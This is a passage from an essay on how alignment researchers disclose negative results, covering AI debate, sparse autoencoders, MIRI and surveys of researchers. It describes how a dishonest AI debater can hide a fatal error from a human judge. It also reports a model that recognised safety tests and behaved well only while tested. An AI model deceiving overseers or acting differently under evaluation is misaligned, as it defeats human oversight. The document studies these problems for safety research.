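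Citations are also a poor measure of attention. People often cite findings they have no plan to work on, and a negative result that ends a line of research leaves few people to cite it. One materials scientist in Springer Nature's survey described publishing data which showed that other researchers were pursuing an approach to removing sulphur from coal only because of false positives. According to the scientist, research in the area then essentially stopped, and the paper was widely read but received few citations.

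Whether the original researchers concede also seems to matter. Eriksson and Simpson (2013), in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, asked 96 Americans online to imagine a striking finding and then a report contradicting it. If the report appeared in a low-ranked journal and the original researchers said nothing, participants still gave the finding a 79% chance of being correct. That fell to 42% if the original researchers accepted the criticism, and to 16% if the report had also appeared in the same prestigious journal as the finding. A second experiment with 182 people showed the same pattern. Participants in both experiments were members of the public judging imaginary studies, and experts who can read the evidence themselves should depend less on such cues. A third experiment tested only the choice of journal, and it also mattered to people with at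 least a master's degree in social science.

### The obfuscated-arguments problem in AI debate

One of the clearest early disclosures in alignment came from people developing debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a human to answer alone. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for flaws.

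Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported tests in which people played both the debaters and the judges. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to cheat and changed the rules to stop most of them. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous term and choose its meaning later, so Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination. Even after these changes, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

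Suppose the dishonest debater defends a false answer with a 100-step argument that has exactly one wrong step. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't tell which step fails, and the dishonest debater doesn't need to know either. If the judge asks about any particular step, the honest debater has to admit that it is 99% likely to be correct. A judge with time to check five steps has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong.

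Breaking the argument into smaller pieces doesn't solve this on its own. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a chain of reasoning that is short for an AI system may become impossibly long once every step is simple enough for a human to judge. Debaters can therefore explore only part of it, and the error may be in a part they don't explore.

Barnes and Christiano wrote that they had no fix and that the problem might be an important limitation. They thought it also affected iterated distillation and amplification, a related proposal that trains AI systems by splitting hard questions into easier ones. They published their post while the project was still under way and included the rules they had tried, so other researchers could see what had failed and why. TYPE III AUDIO, a service that records articles, also brought the post to newcomers by including it among its readings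 from a widely used introductory course on alignment.

Researchers kept working on debate, and some took on the problem of obfuscated arguments. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says the problem affects existing forms of recursive debate, in which debaters keep splitting a question into simpler ones. The dishonest debater can use a strategy that is easy to carry out but leaves its opponent with a much harder task. A newer design called prover-estimator debate aims to avoid this. One reader on LessWrong admired the mathematics but thought it should change few minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions up. The 2025 edition of the Shallow Review, a yearly overview of technical AI safety, lists six outputs on debate, so work on the idea continues on a small scale.

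The later work is unusually good evidence that a negative result changed what people worked on, because it explicitly addresses the problem that result exposed. A fall in the number of debate papers would have been much harder to interpret. The disclosure redirected effort within the debate agenda, which seems like the right response to a flaw that might be fixable.

### MIRI's unpublished research

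The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, disclosed far less. In early 2017 it moved much of its effort to new, engineering-heavy research directions. It described them in 2018 and adopted a policy of keeping results private by default. Such a policy can be sensible for an alignment organisation, because an insight into how AI systems work may also help people build more powerful ones.

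Nearly four years after the work began, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported "less concrete progress than we expected" and said that MIRI was scaling the work back to look for approaches with better odds. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) said that MIRI was considering supporting a more varied set of projects or committing to an entirely new approach, and that some ideas from the old directions might survive in another form. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, a summary on LessWrong, quoted MIRI as "regrouping" and searching for plans that might still work.

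MIRI deserves credit for the announcement. Few organisations say publicly that their largest project has disappointed them, and donors and prospective staff could use the information. But other researchers learned only MIRI's conclusion and its choice to leave. They could not see which approaches it had tried, what had gone wrong, or whether a different team might have done better. Someone with a similar idea in 2021 could easily have repeated the same failed experiments without knowing it.

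The statement was also easy to misread. One reader took it to mean that most of MIRI's effort no longer went to the kind of work it had done before 2017. The reply was that MIRI was still pursuing its older theoretical research, known as agent foundations, and scaling back only the newer directions.

MIRI itself shifted its attention, cutting back the work and spending several years reconsidering its strategy. By January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was pessimistic about the whole field, writing in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. The 2020 announcement gives outsiders too little evidence to connect his pessimism to the 2017 experiments.

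In principle, an organisation can compromise by publishing the approaches that failed and withholding the insights that worked, although a list of failures may reveal what it is working on. It could also share details privately with a few outside researchers, who could then say publicly whether they agreed with the decision to stop. That would make some private evidence public without releasing the research.

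### Informal outlets for small failures

To publish with less effort, interpretability teams at two AI companies release collections of short notes on work that doesn't justify a paper. Google DeepMind's team published one in 2024 and listed replications and negative results among its contents. The team asked readers to treat the notes like ideas from a colleague at a lab meeting, stated its confidence in the findings where it could, and said it expected to be wrong about some of them.

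These notes address two of the reasons researchers give in surveys for not publishing negative results. They take less effort than a paper, and a team can say that it isn't sure whether the method or its own execution failed. They can also come out quickly. Anthropic's team had proposed a training trick for sparse autoencoders in January of that year, and the Google DeepMind notes reported that it did worse than the older method, then described a change that made it competitive. This is more useful to a reader deciding whether to use the trick than a report of the failure alone, or a paper about the improved version that never mentions the original problem.

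Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) show that the format has lasted. The June issue makes the same comparison to a lab meeting and includes minor points that the team is unlikely to turn into a paper. It also shows how easily such an outlet can fill up with positive results, since it presents a promising new technique, although the researchers report a test on which the existing technique beat it.

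Readers of a voluntary collection of notes see the failures a team chose to share, but not how many experiments it ran. This reduces the twenty-attempts problem without eliminating it. A team could help by ending each collection with a one-line description of each thing it had tried since the last one. The notes also go mainly to specialists, so a student choosing between agendas, or a funder comparing them, may never see a short item about a training trick.

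The Shallow Review is easier for such readers to use, because it covers nearly the whole technical field and tracks things that didn't work. Its reviewers go through papers, forum posts and a year of Twitter posts, but spend only about two hours on each entry. They rely on public information and say that they mostly capture work that is easy to write a paper about. So the review can make published failures better known, but it won't include a pilot that a team dropped after three weeks and never mentioned.

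## Sparse autoencoders: negative results and the change of direction that followed

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a much larger negative result in the same informal format, a collection of short notes. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had performed worse than a far simpler method on a safety task. The team said it would cut back its work on SAEs and that the field had probably put too much effort into them. Other groups had published critical results shortly before. This is the best-documented case in alignment research of people disclosing evidence against a popular research direction, because the experiments, the dates and one leading team's reasons are all public.

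### What SAEs do and why interest grew

A language model's internal state at each word or word fragment is a long list of numbers. Researchers have generally found the individual numbers hard to interpret, because each seems to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the model stores more concepts than it has numbers, so it gives each concept its own direction in the space of possible states and lets the directions overlap.

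An SAE tries to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns the list x into a much longer list z, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from z. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where the first part is the error in rebuilding x, ‖z‖₀ is the number of units in z that are active, and λ sets how heavily that number counts. The SAE therefore has to describe each state using only a few of its many units. Another language model then reads passages that activate a unit and writes a label for it, such as "legal terms".

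Sparse autoencoders are attractive because researchers don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for. The main alternative, a linear probe, is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect one property, so researchers first have to choose the property and collect labelled examples.

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso (writing as agarriga) recounts that two teams, one of them at Anthropic, introduced SAEs for language models in 2023, and that excitement peaked in 2024. Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the excitement to Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and was mentoring many young researchers. In May 2024 Anthropic also released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model with a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up, which made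 it mention the bridge constantly. The demonstration was memorable, but Anthropic didn't compare it with simply asking the model to talk about the bridge.

Christopher Potts, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued on Twitter on 5 August 2024 that the "rapid convergence around SAEs" was premature, since no record of successes justified preferring them to all other methods. Potts also recalls meeting junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach to interpretability.

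Researchers had no list of a model's true concepts to check SAEs against, so they mostly measured how accurately an SAE could rebuild the model's state with a given number of active units, and competed to improve that figure. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the Google DeepMind team wrote that it had learned little from this period. Nobody knew what a lower but still substantial error meant for the method's usefulness.

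In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) noted that few negative results had been published. They knew of only two studies in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task, and three in which they had helped, each of which examined a single example. Some failures may have gone unpublished, but Google DeepMind's account suggests that people had run few such tests, much as Bob skips his pilot once Ann has joined. If so, the field needed people to run more tests as well as publish the results.

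Google DeepMind had made this easier in 2024 by releasing Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Potts estimates that training the collection would cost over $200,000 in computing. Sceptics could now test the method, and enthusiasts could build on it, without paying for that training.

### The tests of early 2025

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for steering a model toward a concept, the ability that had made Golden Gate Claude famous. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope units, 500 for each of the four model layers studied. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it used the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the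 three, so an answer that scored 0 on any of them got 0 overall.

They also tested how well each method detected a concept in a passage. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage containing the concept above one that doesn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (guessing scores 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting (asking the model in words) | 0.894 | 0.929 |
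| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in average activity with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE unit chosen by its published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE unit chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

SAEs did badly at both detection and steering, but for different reasons. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the SAE unit for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAEs therefore contained units that tracked the concepts, and much of the failure at detection probably came from misleading labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels explained part of the SAEs' performance and suggested repeating the test with better ones. Choosing units more carefully did not improve steering. Linear probes, which many people later recommended in place of SAEs,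 were even worse at steering.

An SAE could also score well on a popular test of its labels without having found anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia family of open language models and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. In the test, a language model wrote labels for 100 units of each SAE and then used the labels to judge where each unit was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels worked about as well for the random copies, which had learned nothing, as for the trained models.

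It doesn't follow that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Even a random network preserves some of the structure of its input, so an SAE can find a unit that responds to one particular word. In the trained models, but not the random copies, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which would make sense if they stood for more abstract ideas. Heap and colleagues originally called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but later changed the title to identify the metrics as the problem. Someone who saw only the original title could easily have concluded that SAEs were worthless.

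Kantamneni and colleagues looked for a practical task where SAEs would outperform other methods. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling front-page headlines from others, and trained classifiers on either a model's raw activity or the SAE units. They expected SAEs to help when examples are few, one answer is rare, some labels are wrong, or the test data differ from the training data, because classifiers trained on raw activity struggle in those conditions.

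In their main comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on held-back data. With plenty of training data, this practitioner chose the SAE method for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without the SAE option. The option also didn't help when training examples were scarce or one answer was rare. For wrong labels and for test data that differed from the training data, they compared the methods directly, and ordinary probes again did better overall.

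They repeatedly found promising results for SAEs that disappeared when compared with a stronger baseline. When they let the SAE classifier use every word in a passage instead of only the last, it beat the standard last-word classifiers on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. When they also gave an ordinary classifier access to every word, the figure dropped to 8.7%. A team that had stopped before this last comparison could have published a positive result in good faith.

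### Google DeepMind's result and its reasons

In notes that Google DeepMind released in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described training classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They wanted the classifiers to keep working on requests from new sources and in unfamiliar forms, and they expected SAEs to have an advantage over linear probes. A linear probe can pick up any pattern in the model's activity, including accidental quirks of the training examples. The researchers thought a classifier restricted to a few meaningful SAE units would pick up fewer of these quirks.

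Instead, the linear probe handled the new kinds of request better than the SAE-based classifiers did. The researchers trained on 4,046 requests and tested on 3,850 of the new kinds. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data, on the same scale as the detection scores in AxBench. Classifiers based on a single SAE unit could not fit the training examples. Classifiers using about 20 units did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

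Part of the reason is that SAEs lose information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's state, the probe's score on the new data dropped by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the SAEs they had trained further.

SAEs did help the team clean up its data. The team used them to discover that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a classifier could have done well just by detecting question marks. The team corrected this and similar quirks before the comparison, which probably made the linear probe look better than it would have without the SAEs.

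Smith and colleagues explain at length why the failure is hard to interpret. The SAEs may not have learned the relevant concepts cleanly, which better training might fix. Or harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. By the end, the team was no longer sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at this task.

Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone would not have changed their plans. They also cited Wu and colleagues on steering, Kantamneni and colleagues on classification, and Farrell and colleagues on unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model). The shortage of successes worried them too. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they clearly beat simpler methods.

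They decided to put most basic research on SAEs aside, keep using SAEs as a tool, and explore other topics, such as what changes between two versions of a model and how to interpret models deliberately trained to deceive. They also speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. A large investment had made most sense when SAEs seemed likely to transform the rest of interpretability, and that now looked less likely.

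The argument is reasonable, but the four studies overlap. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also worked on Kantamneni's paper, and their teammate Arthur Conmy co-wrote Farrell's. Only AxBench had no author from the team, though Wu and colleagues thanked Nanda for advice on selecting SAE units. AxBench, the Google DeepMind study and most of Kantamneni's experiments also used the Gemma Scope SAEs. A flaw in those SAEs could have affected all three, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a different model with another group's SAEs.

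Suppose each failure is twice as likely if SAEs are not a major advance. Four independent failures would then multiply the odds against SAEs being a major advance by 16, while four failures with a single shared cause would only double them. The real figure is presumably in between.

The informal format probably mattered too. Without it, outsiders might have had to guess why a leading group had stopped publishing on SAEs.

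### What moved afterwards

Google DeepMind shifted its focus the most. By December 2025, its interpretability team was no longer mainly trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and had adopted what it calls a pragmatic approach. The team picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task to use as a proxy, and tries the simplest methods first. Google DeepMind says it had deprioritised SAEs because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's investment, but that it never thought they were useless.

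The Google DeepMind team's main example is work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it could recognise them as tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in the model's activity between two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the tests ran, which raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this simple method, although the team says it would have predicted in 2024 that they would make such a job easier.

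The SAE results only partly explain the December change. The team was also disappointed with ambitious interpretability as a whole, and it points out that newer models, unlike earlier ones, do things worth studying directly, such as recognising tests and showing hints of scheming. The company didn't abandon SAEs altogether. Three weeks after announcing its new approach, it announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its free collection.

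The best figures for the wider field are the rough staff estimates in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Its *Sparse Coding* entry lists the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time staff working on SAEs and related methods, compared with 100 to 200 in the *Reverse engineering* entry and 10 to 50 for unlearning. The review also has a separate entry for the new approach, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025).

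These figures show that a sizeable number of people still worked on SAEs in the year of the negative results, but an estimate for one year can't show whether that number had fallen. The categories also overlap, with Leo Gao of OpenAI listed under both sparse coding and reverse engineering. The sparse coding entry names Thomas Heap and Tim Lawson, who did the study of random copies, so its estimate may include people whose work is finding flaws in SAEs. Paper counts have the same weakness, because every paper that reports a problem with SAEs adds to the total. Criticism could therefore make the method look more popular just as people were losing faith in it.

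Anthropic kept using SAEs, and in June 2026 it called them a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour in its models. Its researchers typically start from a worrying conversation, look at which units are active in it, and follow these up with other methods. But an ordinary SAE describes every word separately, so even a short conversation can produce thousands of activations to interpret.

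Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging a language model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation before giving them to a sparse autoencoder. A language model judge rated the averaged version as describing a turn more completely 77% of the time. The ordinary version was better for picking a turn out of a set of ten, succeeding 95% of the time, compared with 74% for the averaged version.

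According to Potts, Anthropic shifted from SAEs towards transcoders in March 2025, the same month as Google DeepMind's notes. A transcoder imitates what one part of a model computes, whereas an SAE describes the model's state at one point. Whether this shift counts as abandoning SAEs depends on how closely related the two methods are. Google DeepMind's team considers transcoders to have similar strengths and weaknesses to SAEs, and Anthropic's later work shows that it never dropped SAEs entirely.

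### Who persuaded whom

Looking back in 2026, Potts argued that most negative evaluations of SAEs had little influence until influential insiders began to criticise SAEs, and that opinion then shifted irrationally fast. Garriga-Alonso also places the turning point at Google DeepMind's notes, after a period of growing discontent. One research group, led by Lee Sharkey, had given up on SAEs for theoretical reasons, so at least some people had their own reasons for leaving.

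The dates don't show how far the field ignored outsiders. AxBench appeared only about two months before the notes, so people had little time to react. Potts's warning was seven months old by then, but in it he pointed out that evidence was missing and supplied none. The sources also have an interest in the answer. Potts co-wrote AxBench and works on rival methods, and a team explaining its own change of mind would naturally want to credit the evidence.

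Both accounts could be right, since they describe different people. Google DeepMind's team paid attention to outsiders. It listed AxBench among the results that had persuaded it, and in December it thanked Potts, among others, for making many of its points first. Much of the rest of the field may then have followed the team, as people follow fashion leaders in cascade theory. The team had built and released SAEs itself, so admitting its disappointment went against its own interest. In Eriksson and Simpson's experiments, readers likewise doubted a finding much more once the original researchers had accepted the criticism.

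The speed of the change is weaker evidence of irrationality than Potts suggests, because cascades are fragile even when everyone in them is rational. Potts's complaint that researchers gave more weight to Google DeepMind's evidence than to AxBench's is more troubling. AxBench had compared SAEs with many other methods on hundreds of concepts, while Google DeepMind's experiment covered a single task. If researchers were weighing only the experiments, AxBench should have changed their minds at least as much.

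### Whether the field overcorrected

Garriga-Alonso thinks the reaction went too far. People who had been excited about SAEs in 2024 were now saying that they didn't work and implying that everyone should do something else. Garriga-Alonso argues that many SAE units are interpretable and that researchers can use them to trace how a model reaches an answer, provided they keep track of what the SAE leaves out. In Garriga-Alonso's view, the study of random copies mostly showed that automated labelling is weak, and labelling should improve as AI does. Garriga-Alonso estimates that SAEs explain about 80% of the variation in a model's activity and thinks engineering might raise that share.

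Google DeepMind's team is less hopeful about that last point, and said in December 2025 that the error showed no sign of going away. But the main disagreement is about what SAEs are for. Nanda said in a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), that SAEs were "pretty great" at suggesting what might be going on inside a model when researchers didn't know what to expect. They did worse than simple methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

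Most of the negative studies tested the latter kind of job. AxBench measured how well each method could find or produce a named concept, and both probing studies started from labelled examples of a known property. These results are a good reason not to use SAEs for such jobs, but they are much weaker evidence against using them for exploration, where there is no labelled answer to train a simpler method on and it is also harder to prove that an SAE has helped.

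Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both positions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features so they could check which ones an SAE found. In their more realistic setting, three of four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. These three found the most common features and missed nearly all the rest. The fourth design recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore score well on variation explained, the measure that researchers had spent 2024 improving, and still miss most of the features.

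Korznikov and colleagues also trained restricted SAEs on real language models, for example by keeping each unit's direction near its random starting point. The restricted and normal SAEs scored 0.87 and 0.90 respectively for interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 for classification, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing what a model says about a fact.

These SAEs still had room to learn, however. The rule required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees, so a unit that starts out unrelated to a concept can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score of one design fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, and another design explained 58% of the variation instead of 85%. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.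 The results weaken the older evidence in favour of SAEs, because a test that a partly random SAE can pass doesn't show much.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up on AxBench's caveat about poor labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, where users tag each post by topic. They looked for SAE units that were active in posts with a particular tag, kept the best matches and ran them through AxBench's steering test. For several forums, the units steered about as well as LoRA, though still not as well as prompting. In the original AxBench study, LoRA had scored more than three times as high as SAEs.

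Jørgensen and Hansen's results confirm AxBench's measurements but change the explanation for them. When they tried 100 random units with the units' published labels, their results largely matched those of Wu and colleagues. SAEs steered badly as people were then using them, but well-chosen units can steer much better. However, the procedure needs labelled examples, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. The researchers also picked out the best matches, so their results don't show how well a typical unit works. They call this kind of steering "controlled damage" to a model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

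Together, these findings support Google DeepMind's decision to treat SAEs as one tool among several, but not the blunter claim that SAEs don't work. Garriga-Alonso's charge of overcorrection is fair against people who make that claim. Smith and colleagues didn't make it. They wrote that SAE research was still valuable and that they couldn't tell which flaws were fundamental and which were fixable. People evidently left out some of that caution as they spread the news.

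That could have started a second cascade, in which researchers left SAEs because a respected team had left, whatever their own results showed. Some newcomers with no results of their own may well have done this. But a full cascade would have emptied the area, and some researchers stayed. Anthropic had found uses for SAEs and carried on. Garriga-Alonso had found SAEs no help at all in research, but still thought the method promising after reading the critical studies. Jørgensen and Hansen worked on a weakness that AxBench had openly described.

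Disclosure probably helped keep researchers from abandoning SAEs as uniformly as they had rushed to adopt them. Google DeepMind published its experiments along with its decision, so other teams could check whether SAEs had failed at anything resembling their own work. We can't tell from publications how many of those who left had made that check and how many had simply followed, because that depends on what they privately believed at the time.

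## Asking researchers anonymously what they believe

When a field rushes towards a method or away from it, some researchers probably have doubts they haven't voiced. The simplest way to find out is to ask everyone what they believe, anonymously and all at once. Answering takes a few minutes, far less time than writing up a failed experiment, and nobody has to defend an answer in public. Whether a survey reveals anything new depends on what the organisers ask and how they collect the answers.

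### Recovering evidence from a cascade

Ann, Bob and Carol herded because they chose in turn and could see the earlier choices. Survey organisers can avoid this by collecting answers simultaneously, or at least by hiding the running total from people who haven't answered yet.

By the time anyone runs a survey, though, people can usually see which way the field is going. Suppose a cascade has started after Ann and Bob joined a direction, and someone asks a hundred later researchers whether it is promising. Those with favourable evidence of their own think there is an 88% chance that the direction is good. Those with unfavourable evidence still think there is a 57% chance, because of what they infer from Ann and Bob's choices. Both groups therefore answer yes, whether or not the direction is good.

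Asking for credences, the probability each person gives to a claim, gets around this.

| Answers from people in the cascade | If the direction is good | If the direction is bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say that it is promising | 100% | 100% |
| Give a credence of 88% | 70% | 30% |
| Give a credence of 57% | 30% | 70% |
| Average credence | 78% | 66% |

An average of 66% here means that most people's own evidence was unfavourable. It looks like mild optimism because all hundred of them counted the same two early choices. Someone who knew how much those choices had raised the average could subtract their effect and conclude that the direction was almost certainly bad.

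In a real field nobody knows how much to subtract. Organisers can get closer by asking people what they would think if they set aside other people's views. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a write-up of 17 interviews with AI safety experts in 2023 and 2024, asked participants to rely on their own picture of the world and avoid deferring to others. This is hard, because people often forget where they got an opinion.

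Anonymity helps when people know they disagree but keep quiet to protect their reputations. It would change nothing in Carol's cascade, because nobody there is hiding an opinion.

### What an audience does to dissent

Some of the best evidence that an audience discourages disagreement comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff taped its meetings to prepare the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts. It soon agreed to publish the old ones, and future ones after five years. Economists could then compare what members said when they thought the discussion was private with what they said when they knew the transcripts would be published.

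Meade and Stasavage (2004) found in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* that members became less willing to voice disagreement. In *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) counted the cases among voting members, excluding 1993.

| | 1989–92 | 1994–97 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opinions and votes on the interest rate | 325 | 320 |
| Spoke against the chairman's proposal | 48 | 27 |
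| Voted against it | 35 | 13 |
| Spoke against it but voted for it | 27 | 16 |

Spoken disagreement fell from 15% to 8%. Swank and colleagues argue that much of the real debate moved to informal discussions before the official meetings. Laurence Meyer, who joined the Fed's board in 1996, later described its Monday meetings as a truer exchange of ideas than the official meeting the next day. The presidents of the regional reserve banks did not attend the Monday meetings, so they lost access to the arguments made there.

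The fall in dissenting votes is harder to attribute to the new policy, because the Fed disclosed how members voted in both periods. Yet dissenting votes fell more steeply than spoken dissent. Members may have reached agreement in advance, or they may have disagreed less in the later period. Swank and colleagues checked several indicators and found no sign that setting interest rates had become easier after 1993. But comparing two four-year periods can't separate the effect of the transcripts from everything else that changed.

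In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) compared newer members with experienced ones, who had less need to prove themselves. In the policy discussion, publicity made the newer members interject less, cover fewer topics and use less dissenting language. But in the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, they used more figures and covered more topics. They also gained influence over what their colleagues, especially Greenspan, talked about. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation probably did at least as much good as conformity did harm.

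Anonymity could therefore have a drawback for researchers too. It removes the fear of looking foolish, but also the reward for looking well informed, so someone filling in an anonymous form gains nothing by running a pilot first. Surveys work well for collecting evidence people already have, but do little to encourage them to gather more.

The committee's meetings were also private rather than anonymous, since everyone in the room knew who was speaking. Members seem to have held back even there. Corrected figures in Meade (2005), *The FOMC*, show that 11.8% of voting members' stated views on the interest rate went against Greenspan's proposal, compared with 19.3% for members who had no vote at the time. Only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Meade also cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40% in the justices' internal votes and 9% in their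 official decisions. Such a gap need not come from fear, since people may accept a decision they mildly dislike for the sake of the institution. But anyone reading only the official record would have badly underestimated the disagreement.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Even honest, independent answers can mislead when only a minority has the crucial evidence. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

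One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, presumably because it is a large and famous city, and expected nearly everyone to agree. People who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outnumbered. As a result, the average prediction for "yes" was higher than the actual share, which made "no", the correct answer, the surprisingly popular one.

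The same method can turn a majority in favour of a research agenda into evidence against it. Suppose 60% of researchers call an agenda promising, but they predicted, on average, that 75% would. Suppose also that everyone knows 90% of researchers would call the agenda promising if it were good, and 60% would even if it were bad, because it is attractive on the surface. Before considering their own evidence, they all put the odds that it is good at 4 to 3.

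| | Calls the agenda promising | Does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credence that the agenda is good | 67% | 25% |
| Predicted share who call it promising | 80% | 67.5% |

Each person predicts an average of 90% and 60%, weighted by their credence that the agenda is good or bad. If the agenda is bad, the average prediction is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 67.5 = 75%, which is higher than the actual share of 60%. If the agenda is good, the average prediction is about 79%, which is lower than the actual share of 90%. Because people are unsure whether the agenda is good, their predictions always fall between 60% and 90%, so we can tell which case holds by checking whether the actual share is above or below the average prediction.

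Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and confidence alone can't always identify the correct answer. Two situations can produce identical votes and confidence but have opposite correct answers, because people started with different shared evidence in each. People's predictions of how others will vote provide information about how much of everyone's opinion comes from shared evidence. The earlier survey of a hundred researchers lacked this information.

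They tried the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where they also asked for confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than weighting votes by confidence. An average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The method corrects for this repeated counting. It cut errors by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people had predicted a nearly even split, which left little room for a surprise.

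In a full cascade, the method fails if the question is yes or no. Everybody says the direction is promising and predicts that everybody else will too, so the result matches the prediction. Asking people to predict the average credence would fix this. In the earlier example, if the direction is bad, people would predict an average of 74% and the actual average would be 66%. If it is good, they would predict 76% and the actual average would be 78%. These gaps are small, and real people would have trouble predicting an average that precisely.

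Respondents who want an agenda to win can also cheat by predicting less support for it than they really expect, which makes its actual support look surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring rule that rewards honest answers. In alignment, I worry more about innocent mistakes, since people may overestimate support for a view because its supporters post more often.

### What alignment researchers said, and what they thought others would say

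In 2024, AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research agenda, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom responded to posts on LessWrong. Respondents rated their agreement with various statements on a five-point scale, then said what they thought the community as a whole believed (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*).

They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave). Practical work on improving models came next, followed by plans to have AI solve alignment, and theoretical work came last. Respondents guessed these preferences accurately.

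Respondents guessed their colleagues' views much less accurately on other subjects. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they thought that the community did. Most also rejected the view that alignment research is incompatible with capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, but they expected others to hold it. They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their colleagues valued high intelligence over qualities such as a strong work ethic.

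This suggests that opinions about research directions were not hidden, at least among respondents. If many had privately thought interpretability overrated but assumed that everyone else rated it highly, they would have guessed higher ratings than people actually gave. That counts against reputational herding as the main reason for the field's broad preferences.

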